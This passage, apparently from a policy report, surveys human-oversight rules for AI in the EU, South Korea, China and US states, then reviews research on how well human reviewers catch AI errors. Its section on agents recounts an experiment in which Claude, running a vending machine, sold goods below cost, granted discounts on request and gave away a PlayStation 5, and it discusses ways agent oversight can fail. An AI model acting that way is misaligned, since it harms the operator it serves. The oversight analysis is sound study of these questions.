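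The duty extends well beyond newspapers. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), it covers a listed company's reports to investors, a lifestyle website's article on diets and disease, and a weather service's storm warning on social media. It does not cover fantasy novels, ordinary advertisements or a consultant's advice to a client.

Under the guidelines, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text and checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system does not count. The exemption no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. The publisher must also make the identity and contact details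 of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find.

The Commission's guidelines are more specific about what a reviewer does than Articles 14 and 26. Under the guidelines, an editor has to check the facts in an AI-generated summary of a town council meeting before publishing it without a label, while the Act lets a bank and its supplier decide whether an officer looks at a particular loan refusal. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of the law, and the EU Court of Justice could interpret it differently.

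The labelling exemption is unlikely to create many review jobs, because adding a label takes much less work than a review. Suppose a news site publishes 90 AI-written summaries a day and each takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all takes 15 hours, or about two people's work, while labelling them takes almost no time. The site will pay for the review only if it fears that labels would put readers off, or if it wants the facts checked anyway. Newspapers that already edit everything need no new process. The voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content lets media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

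A publisher that uses freelancers keeps its own duty. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that an organisation remains the deployer when contractors operate the system on its behalf and under its control. Publishing unlabelled AI-generated text without a real review can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies.

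### Sufficient staff for platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) comes closer to a staffing rule, because it requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee and evaluate the effects of decisions that their automated systems take or support. It covers companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms, and protects self-employed workers as well as employees.

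Workers can use the requirement for "sufficient" reviewers to challenge understaffing, even though it sets no minimum number. If drivers wait three weeks for an answer, their union can cite the backlog as evidence that the company has too few reviewers. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the union would first have to show that "necessary support" includes having enough colleagues.

Human overseers need competence, training and the authority to override the system. Platforms may not dismiss them, discipline them or treat them badly for doing the job. This protects reviewers whose managers resent overrides, a problem the AI Act does not address. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must act, which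 may mean changing the system or switching it off.

Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or take any other equally harmful decision. The exceptions for contract and consent in Article 22 of the GDPR don't apply to this rule. Uber's automatic deactivations between 2018 and 2022 would therefore have broken it, however good the appeal process. A platform that suspects fraud overnight must either have someone on duty to make the decision or leave the account open until the office reopens.

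Workers can also demand an explanation of automated decisions and ask the platform to review them, and the platform must reply within two weeks. A platform that makes 1,000 decisions a month to suspend accounts and spends 15 minutes on each would need 250 hours of work, or less than two full-time employees, plus time for the reviews that workers request. This cost is modest for a large company, which weakens the argument that such a rule is impractical. But the directive sets no minimum time for the human decision either, so a dispute like the one over Uber's staff in Kraków could easily recur.

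Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a driver may have to rely on the GDPR instead.

### South Korea and China

Unlike the EU, South Korea already applies a general duty of human oversight. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 34 requires businesses that offer *high-impact* AI, which includes hiring and loan screening, to ensure that people manage and supervise the system. They must also have a risk management plan, take measures to protect users, and keep records of what they have done.

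The Korean article is much shorter than the EU's. It has no list of abilities like the one in Article 14(4), requires no two-person check, and doesn't set the number of supervisors. The government can order a company to correct a breach. A company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is probably less than a bank in Seoul would spend on one additional loan officer. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

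In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human personality and offer emotional companionship. If a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the provider would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. These requirements come from the consultation draft, which was not binding.

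A takeover duty of that sort would require the company to have trained people available at all hours, however rarely they are needed, because a crisis conversation can't wait until morning. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees. The software also determines when a human gets involved, so no one sees a crisis that it fails to detect. Under Article 14, detection would be part of the overseer's job, since the overseer must be able to monitor the system for unexpected performance.

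### Whether anyone can oversee an agent

All these rules are harder to apply to AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that plan by themselves, use outside tools and carry out chains of actions. An officer can accept or reject the result of a credit-scoring system, but an agent may send an email, place an order and change a database before anyone has looked at what it is doing.

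In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the AI Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without human involvement. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when deployed, its risks stay fairly stable, and the humans involved have distinct roles. They open with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found products that people wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to employees who asked, and lost money over the month. A later version did better at Anthropic's offices but then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5.

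The losses were trivial, and no single wrong output explains them. An overseer who approved each discount separately might have found most of them reasonable, and reading only the monthly accounts would have revealed the losses too late to prevent them.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) accept that approving every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent and that reviewing overall patterns is too coarse to prevent some harms. They propose that a person oversee the agent before it acts by writing a "normative agenda", which sets out the rules, limits and values the agent must respect and the conditions under which it must hand a matter to a human. After the agent acts, the person inspects the logs and the agent's reasons, and revises the agenda for the next round.

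One example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. The agenda might let it decline routine invitations, forbid it to share unpublished results, and require it to pass every journalist's message to her. A human secretary would learn much of this from conversation and from working in the group, but she can't rely on an agent to do so. She therefore has to write down commitments she would normally leave unspoken. Otherwise the correspondence as a whole could damage the group's reputation even if each reply were polite and accurate.

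Baum and colleagues discuss several ways an agenda can fail. The person who writes it may write a poor rule, the rule may lose its meaning when someone turns it into settings for the agent, the agent may not comply, or the writer may miss the problem when she inspects the logs. They also discuss the danger that an agenda gives its writer only an illusion of control.

Baum and colleagues consider advance oversight arguably compatible with Article 14. The article's text partly supports this view, because it ties oversight measures to the system's level of autonomy and doesn't require a human to approve each action. But Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use, which includes overriding its output and stopping it. Written rules can't provide that by themselves. An agent that escalates problems to an inbox nobody reads would not meet the requirement,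 however good its written rules. Baum and colleagues treat advance rules and live intervention as complements.

Advance oversight partly addresses the objection that an agent leaves no useful moment for a human to act. But Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that many agents are not high-risk systems, and advance oversight doesn't address that. Article 14 covers an agent only if its intended use is on the Act's list, or if the agent is a regulated product or a safety component of one. The research group's email agent probably isn't covered, so the group can decide whether anyone oversees it.

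The choice of method also changes the amount of work. If the email agent handled 40 messages an hour and its owner took a minute to approve each one, she would spend 40 minutes of every hour on approvals. If only two went on her agenda, she would spend two minutes an hour, plus some time each week on the logs and rules. That work requires her knowledge of the group and its correspondents, and there is too little of it to justify hiring anyone.

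## United States laws that require a human to confirm or make the decision

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR or to the oversight duties that the EU's AI Act places on banks and employers. State legislatures have written most of the country's human review rules, usually for one sector each. The wording of these rules ranges from "involvement" to "affirmative review". *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) sorts these laws and bills into four categories, which differ in how much the human's judgement counts.

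| Category | Enacted law | Bill, as of August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple human review | Virginia HB 1642 (2025): AI may not make critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement" | Several bills: companies would only report whether a person takes part |
| Worker in command of the tool | None among Khan's examples | Federal Right to Override Act: health workers could override clinical software in a patient's interest |
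| More weight for human evaluation | California SB 947 (2026): the employer must "direct a human to corroborate the decision" | Washington SB 5956: schools could not discipline students over a prediction without an independent human investigation |
| Functions reserved to people | Texas SB 815 (2025): insurers may not use algorithms to deny health benefits | Illinois SB 3702: AI could not carry out nursing assessments, care plans or triage decisions |

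### Simple review and authority over the tool

Virginia's law covers decisions such as bail, sentencing and parole. Judges and parole boards already made these decisions, so the law keeps them in that role and creates few or no new posts. Khan counts it among the most minimal human oversight requirements. A judge who adopts a risk score after thirty seconds would presumably still count as involved.

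Kentucky's SB 4, a 2025 law on public services, is even less strict, because whether a person reviews an algorithmic decision depends on the level of risk and on what the agency uses the system for. Some bills elsewhere in the US would excuse a business from disclosing its use of AI if a human has reviewed the result, such as a healthcare document. The EU has a similar exemption from its labelling rule, but the European Commission's guidelines require the reviewer to check the substance. Khan warns that a cursory review can be enough to avoid disclosure under the American bills.

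Bills in the worker-in-command category would give the person using the tool a right to "reject, modify, and override" its output. California's SB 1011 would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model, and the original version of New York's SB 8451 would have let media workers approve, deny or change AI-generated content in the newsroom. California's AB 2575 concerns who is liable when a health worker's AI system causes harm.

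An earlier version of SB 1011 also prohibited performance metrics that might pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations. The removal of that prohibition is a loss, because a control room operator with full authority to override the software may still avoid doing so if every override counts against their monthly figures.

Unions support these bills partly to keep jobs and partly to protect the quality of the jobs that remain. *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* (Khan and Bernhardt, 2025) argues that software can take over particular tasks without replacing anyone, leaving workers with less skill, less autonomy and a faster pace. Khan adds that lower pay eventually follows. If this is right, employment figures will miss much of the damage, because a claims specialist who now only confirms a machine's output is still counted as a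 claims specialist.

Civil society groups, rather than unions, sponsored many of the dozens of human-in-the-loop bills that Khan and Bernhardt reviewed. That makes it harder to dismiss the whole movement as job protection, although some supporters may also want to protect jobs.

### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, is one of the laws that give human evaluation more weight. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies to private and public employers from 1 July 2027. The final version is narrower than the one Khan described in August, which also covered hiring and promotion and called for the reviewer to gather independent evidence.

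The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars an employer from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The definition of such a system covers much more than what most people would call AI, including statistical models that produce a score. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if it can't be corroborated or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

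The Act does not define "primarily relies". Suppose a warehouse's software ranks workers by speed, and a manager dismisses the slowest ten after checking their attendance records. The employer could argue that attendance mattered just as much as the ranking. If so, the Act would not require corroboration or a notice for these dismissals.

Another clause makes that argument harder to win. Once someone shows in a legal case that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the Act. But the clause begins with a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and omits dismissal, apparently because lawmakers removed deactivation from the rest of the bill and missed it here. Employers may well argue that the burden of proof doesn't shift in dismissal cases, which matter most.

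The reviewer can corroborate the decision with personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. The reviewer can also use "data that was collected or used to produce the [automated system's] output". An earlier version of the bill, described in a bill analysis for the California Legislature, required an "independent investigation".

This change could make the review much less useful. If the software reports that a warehouse worker scanned 80 parcels an hour, a reviewer can confirm the figure by opening the same scanner log. That would catch a calculation error, but not a faulty scanner or a supervisor's decision to move the worker to the heavy goods aisle. The Act also does not require the reviewer to have any training, time or independence, so the reviewer could be the supervisor who wants to dismiss the worker.

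The employee receives a separate written notice when the employer announces the decision. The notice must state that the employer primarily relied on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output, and it must name a contact. The employee can then ask for a description of their own data that the system used. If the employer denies that it primarily relied on a system, the employee gets no notice and may never learn that one was involved. People who try to challenge automated decisions under the GDPR face a similar obstacle.

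Employees have no right to sue under the Act. California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. In court, they can also seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees. An earlier version let workers sue, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. That version also gave workers a copy of the last 12 months of their data and covered account deactivation. The signed Act protects only employees, so drivers whom a ride-hailing app treats as independent contractors get less protection from it than drivers in the EU get from the Platform Work Directive.

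### How much work corroboration creates

SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts a 2018 letter in which Amazon's lawyer said its system tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people through an automatic system and said supervisors could override the process. Its Baltimore warehouse had about 2,500 full-time staff and dismissed roughly 300 for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018.

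If a California warehouse dismissed 300 people in a year and a manager spent an hour corroborating each case, the work would take 300 hours, or about a sixth of one full-time employee's year. Formal warnings could add many more hours if they count as discipline, because employers usually issue many warnings for each dismissal. Even so, an employer would normally give this work to existing managers.

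In the same example, reviewing all 300 cases costs $18,000 at a hypothetical wage of $60 an hour, while skipping the reviews could cost $150,000 in penalties if each case counts as one violation. An employer that considered only the basic penalty would save money by skipping the reviews unless it expected to be caught in more than about one case in eight. Punitive damages and bad publicity would make skipping them less attractive, but workers can't sue under the law themselves, and the Labor Commissioner also has many other laws to enforce.

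### Why the first No Robo Bosses bill failed

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, on 13 October 2025. It would have covered hiring and performance evaluations as well as discipline and dismissal, according to the CHRO Association's *California Passes Law Restricting Use of AI*. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* (2025) reports that it would also have required employers to give detailed notice before using AI in such decisions.

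SmarterArticles reports that Newsom objected to the bill because it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using "the most innocuous tools". The objection had some merit, since a shop that used software to draw up a shortlist for a weekend job would have had to prepare notices for people who might never be harmed. But advance notice would have let workers learn about a system before they had anything to dispute, which the later notice can't do.

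State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote both bills, dropped advance notice from the second. In *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, his office promised that the bill would require "independent verification" of the system's output and ban using workers' personal information to predict what they would do. The signed Act has a much narrower ban, on predicting and punishing the exercise of legal rights.

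The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, and its president, Lorena Gonzalez, described the aim as "bosses should have souls". A California Assembly committee analysis lists the California Nurses Association and the advocacy group TechEquity Action as supporters, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer who represents employers, complained that they would have to jump through ten hoops for each tool. Her complaint applies more to SB 7 than to the signed Act, which, apart from a short list of banned uses, imposes no requirements on an employer that uses software only for shifts or training.

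SB 947 does not apply where a collective agreement explicitly waives it and provides protection from algorithmic management. A well-organised workforce may do better under such an agreement, because it can specify who reviews a dismissal and what they must look at.

### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 applies from 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 AI Act that never took effect. The new Act drops the old one's mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. The remaining duties are largely to inform people and to review decisions on request.

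The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions on employment, lending, housing, education, insurance and public services when an automated system "materially influences" them, meaning that the system's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. The bill reaches much further than California's privacy rules, which exclude decisions that a competent person really analyses. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the Colorado bill also has no minimum company size and includes nonprofits.

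If such a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person can correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review", which the Act defines in more detail than most American laws. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. They must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, understand the system's limits and the main factors behind its output, and not default to that output. The deployer must offer all this only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a company with thousands of requests may argue that it can't afford to answer them all.

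The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes their main provisions. The rules presume that a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. In the rules' own example, a hiring manager studies work samples and interviews every candidate, but the presumption still applies because the manager also sees each candidate's AI score.

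An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided:

- They independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the system's output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review.
- They had expertise in the subject.
- The employer made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

The careful manager can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the review, but a manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot.

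This puts the burden of proof on the employer, which can record how long a recruiter spent on a file, something a rejected applicant has no way of knowing. Many employers will have to start keeping these records. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had reached a decision, though firms did track how fast recruiters worked.

Counting departures from the score as evidence gives employers a reason to record overrides and perhaps to stop discouraging them. It could also tempt a company to stage a few overrides, and a regulator would learn nothing from those about the other files.

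### What Colorado's employers are likely to do

An employer that fails to rebut the presumption has to comply with the Act but commits no offence, and for many employers complying will be cheaper than reviewing every rejection. The employer from the earlier example would have to send out explanations, but would spend only about 30 hours a month answering requests for review. Examining every rejection would take 500 hours a month, plus time to document the work. The presumption makes it harder to avoid the Act by using a sham reviewer, but it doesn't make real review of every applicant any cheaper, so many employers will probably set up a small appeals team instead.

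The rules do protect that team's work from automation. An employer must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days, and AI "may not assist" in the review. If reviewers could use a language model to summarise the file and draft the answer, the work might take five hours instead of 30.

Business groups objected to the presumption while the rules were in draft. In August, the attorney general had offered two possible standards, which differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). One factor in the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) was whether the decision matched the output. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that a match does not establish causation, because a person may reach the same conclusion from separate evidence.

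The Chamber is right about the logic, but a presumption determines who has to produce the evidence rather than establishing causation. The adopted rules let the careful human produce that evidence. A stronger objection is that small employers will find the record-keeping hard, since the Act doesn't exempt them.

AFSA, a trade association for consumer lenders, warned that businesses might have two months or less between the final rules and the start date to find qualified reviewers, train them, give them access to primary evidence and set up tracking (AFSA, 2026). In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber asked for at least twelve months and complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of the cost to businesses. The lack of analysis also makes it harder to estimate how many reviewers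 the Act will require. Consumer groups, including EPIC, pressed for stronger rules.

Enforcement may be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and individuals gain no new right to sue. A company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

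A court order is also holding up enforcement. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 Act, and a federal court granted a stay on 27 April 2026 at the joint request of xAI and the attorney general. According to the National Law Review, the replacement Act made many of xAI's claims moot by removing the duties on algorithmic discrimination at the centre of the case. Staney reported on 3 December that the stay would last until two weeks after the judge's ruling, and that the adopted rules were not yet final.

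### Health insurance and other work reserved to people

Colorado's Act mostly exempts health insurers and hospitals, except as employers. Other states have dealt with them separately, because patients and doctors object strongly to the use of software to deny treatment. California started the trend in 2024 with SB 1120. Khan and Bernhardt write that only a licensed physician can make the final decision to deny a health benefit under that law, and that dozens of states introduced their own versions. The statute also allows other licensed health professionals who are competent in the clinical question to make that decision.

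Washington's SB 5395, passed in 2026, requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a benefit. Texas's SB 815, from 2025, goes further, and Khan describes it as an outright ban on using algorithms to deny benefits. Insurers in Texas can still use software for administrative support and fraud detection.

A hypothetical insurer receives 50,000 requests for treatment a month, and its software would approve 45,000 and refuse 5,000. In Washington, a doctor has to review the 5,000 proposed refusals. In Texas, the software is not allowed to propose refusals, but it could perhaps still approve the easy cases and pass the other 5,000 to a doctor without a recommendation. Doctors would review the same number of files in both states, but the doctor in Texas would have no proposed refusal to agree with, which removes one cause of automation bias.

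These laws may preserve more work than they create. Before SB 1120, California already allowed only doctors and other qualified professionals to make such refusals, so the new law mainly stops insurers from automating a task that people were doing. The number of doctors this keeps in work depends on how long they spend on each claim, which the states leave largely to the insurers.

Some states have reserved whole occupations for humans. Illinois has prohibited replacing mental health workers and community college teachers with AI, and Nevada has done the same for mental health counsellors in schools. Rhode Island's S 2197 bars AI from replacing therapeutic functions but lets it support care delivery. The Illinois nursing bill instead lists specific tasks that only a nurse could perform, including decisions on admission, discharge and transfer.

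Laws of this kind protect jobs more directly than a duty to review does, and their supporters are fairly open about this. But the laws don't set the number of jobs. A hospital that must leave assessments to nurses can use AI for the nurses' paperwork, then employ fewer nurses and have each one do more assessments.

### Federal agencies and federal pre-emption

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' own use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place, including training operators and ensuring suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, agencies also had to give people affected by a decision timely human review and a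 chance to appeal.

An agency that could not meet these requirements had to stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver. Like Article 26 of the AI Act, the memorandum does not specify a number of reviewers or a minimum time per case. It binds agencies, not private companies such as banks or warehouse operators.

Technology companies want Congress to override state AI laws. Khan and Bernhardt call this especially worrying for unions, because states and cities have long led on labour standards. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 a federal bill to override Colorado's law was stuck in committee, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026). The date in that headline is the start date of the repealed Act.

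In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same executive order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws that the administration considers onerous. An executive order can't overturn a state law by itself, though a court or Congress could later. When Zweifel-Keegan wrote on 20 November 2026, Colorado's Act and California's privacy rules were both still due to apply from 1 January.

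The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 already limits the state insurance rules. It largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through a private employer. The Texas ban therefore probably doesn't protect a worker in Dallas whose employer pays medical claims out of its own funds.

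## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Laws that require human oversight assume that people who check an AI system's decisions will correct more of them than they make worse. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this assumption is mostly false. Green surveyed 41 documents on government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and papers on two controversial kinds of risk-scoring tool. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed officials' freedom to disagree with the software, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

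According to Green, none of these approaches protects people reliably, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The policies also do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to consult it.

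Green also shares Elish's concern that reviewers become a "moral crumple zone," taking the blame for a bad system's errors. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a false face match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. This concern would apply even if reviewers caught most errors. Experiments and field studies are needed to determine whether they do.

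### Reviewers at work

The field evidence that Green collected is mixed. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode software that recommended whether to release defendants, but mainly to detain people it would have released. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants whom the software had scored the same. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better and overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

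An override rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how well reviewers catch errors. A low rate may come from a good system or from an inattentive reviewer, and the American judges had a high rate for bad reasons. These cases all predate 2022 and involve older tools than today's language models. *Humanwashing* proposes surveying practitioners about how often they now override AI systems and observing their daily work. Such surveys would be useful only if they also recorded whether the overrides were right.

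### An experiment with recruiters and lenders

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with people who make hiring and lending decisions for a living. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. To imitate job performance, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To imitate repaying a loan, they received money that tripled in value and chose how much to send back to the lender.

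The researchers then trained AI models to predict how well each applicant had done. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told everyone with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

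The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice. They favoured women without AI, neither sex with the fair AI, and men with the generic AI. The generic AI also made them biased against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice, and on average they earned no more than colleagues who got no advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The result is discouraging because the professionals rejected much of the useful advice but were still influenced by the AI's discriminatory bias.

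The researchers deliberately gave the AI no information that the professionals lacked, but the professionals had no extra information either. This probably made them look worse than they would at work, where a recruiter can, for example, phone a former employer. In follow-up interviews, participants said they added value by assessing someone's particular situation, but the experiment gave them little chance to do this.

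### Strong models and weaker users

A Yale experiment suggests that people can also lose the advantage of a very good system. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded their work out of 7.

On analysis and writing tasks, people averaged 3.52 working alone and 4.34 with AI. Merali also tested the models alone on these tasks. The weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7, so people using them did better than the models alone. The strongest models scored above 6, but people using them still averaged about 4.35, no better than people using the weakest.

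Merali concludes that users actively degraded the strongest models' work, but they may never have seen work that good. Merali collected the models' solo answers separately, and a participant who asked for something vague may have received a mediocre draft. Still, a grade of 5 or more doubled participants' pay from $15 to $30, so they had good reason to keep an excellent draft if they recognised one. The experiment is better evidence about working with AI than about legal oversight, because participants were using a chatbot to do a task rather than checking a finished decision.

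*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

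Two of the experiments behind this average had the same design, and each used an AI that was right 73% of the time. People sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, reviewers are least able to correct an AI system when it is better at the task than they are.

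### When review creates as many errors as it removes

Reviewers can overturn correct decisions, and when most decisions are correct, even a low rate of such mistakes can offset most of the errors they fix. Suppose a bank's AI system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 5% are wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions. The reviewer fixes 20 of the 50 errors but creates 19 new ones among the 950 correct decisions, leaving 49 errors. At ten minutes a file, the review takes about 167 hours, more than a month of one employee's time.

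The balance depends heavily on how good the system is. This table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the system.

| System's errors per 1,000 decisions | Errors caught | Errors created | Errors after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 32 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 23 |

In general, review reduces the number of errors only if *c* × *p* is greater than *f* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly changes. For the reviewer in the table, the break-even point is an error rate of about 4.8%. At the 93% error rate of Michigan's MIDAS system, the same reviewer would remove 372 errors in every 1,000 fraud findings and introduce one or two new ones. This helps explain why adding human reviewers to a very inaccurate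 system can look successful.

Counting errors treats them as equally bad, which they rarely are. If the 1,000 decisions are all loan refusals, the reviewer gives loans to 20 people who deserved them and 19 who didn't. A regulator worried about wrongful refusals might accept that result, though the bank might not. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a reviewer who prevents a few disasters could be effective despite making a larger number of small mistakes.

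The example also assumes that the reviewer stays equally alert as errors become rarer. This is optimistic, since someone who has just read 200 correct files has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

### Why reviewers fail, and whether the legal remedies work

Of these causes, lawmakers address *automation bias* most directly. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to help overseers remain aware of it. Research that Green cites suggests that awareness is a weak remedy, because training reduces the bias only somewhat and it persists even after explicit instructions to check the machine. A more promising method is to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the system's answer, which improved results in experiments. The standard proposed by the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights would push employers towards this method, but none of the laws described above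 expressly requires it.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output. Explanations can help with this, but they can also make people trust wrong answers more. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a skin diagnosis study in which non-experts trusted a language model's explanations whether or not they were correct, and found vague ones more convincing. Wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians. This result supports the legal requirement that reviewers be competent, although Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of participant type across their much larger set of experiments.

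Rare errors give a reviewer few chances to learn what a mistake looks like. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had experiments that told participants the right answer afterwards. A typical participant had one session, about 30 cases and no practice.

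With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (by 0.12), and without it they did worse (by 0.17). When the AI also gave explanations, the gain with feedback was larger (0.30), and so was the loss without it (0.31). The estimates for feedback are uncertain, and none of the studies assigned it at random, so something else about those experiments may explain the improvement.

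Article 14 requires that overseers be able to monitor a system for anomalies, but it does not require anyone to tell them afterwards whether they were right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. This is difficult in lending because a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but never whether a refused applicant would have. Testing reviewers with known errors placed in their queue would also provide some of the missing feedback.

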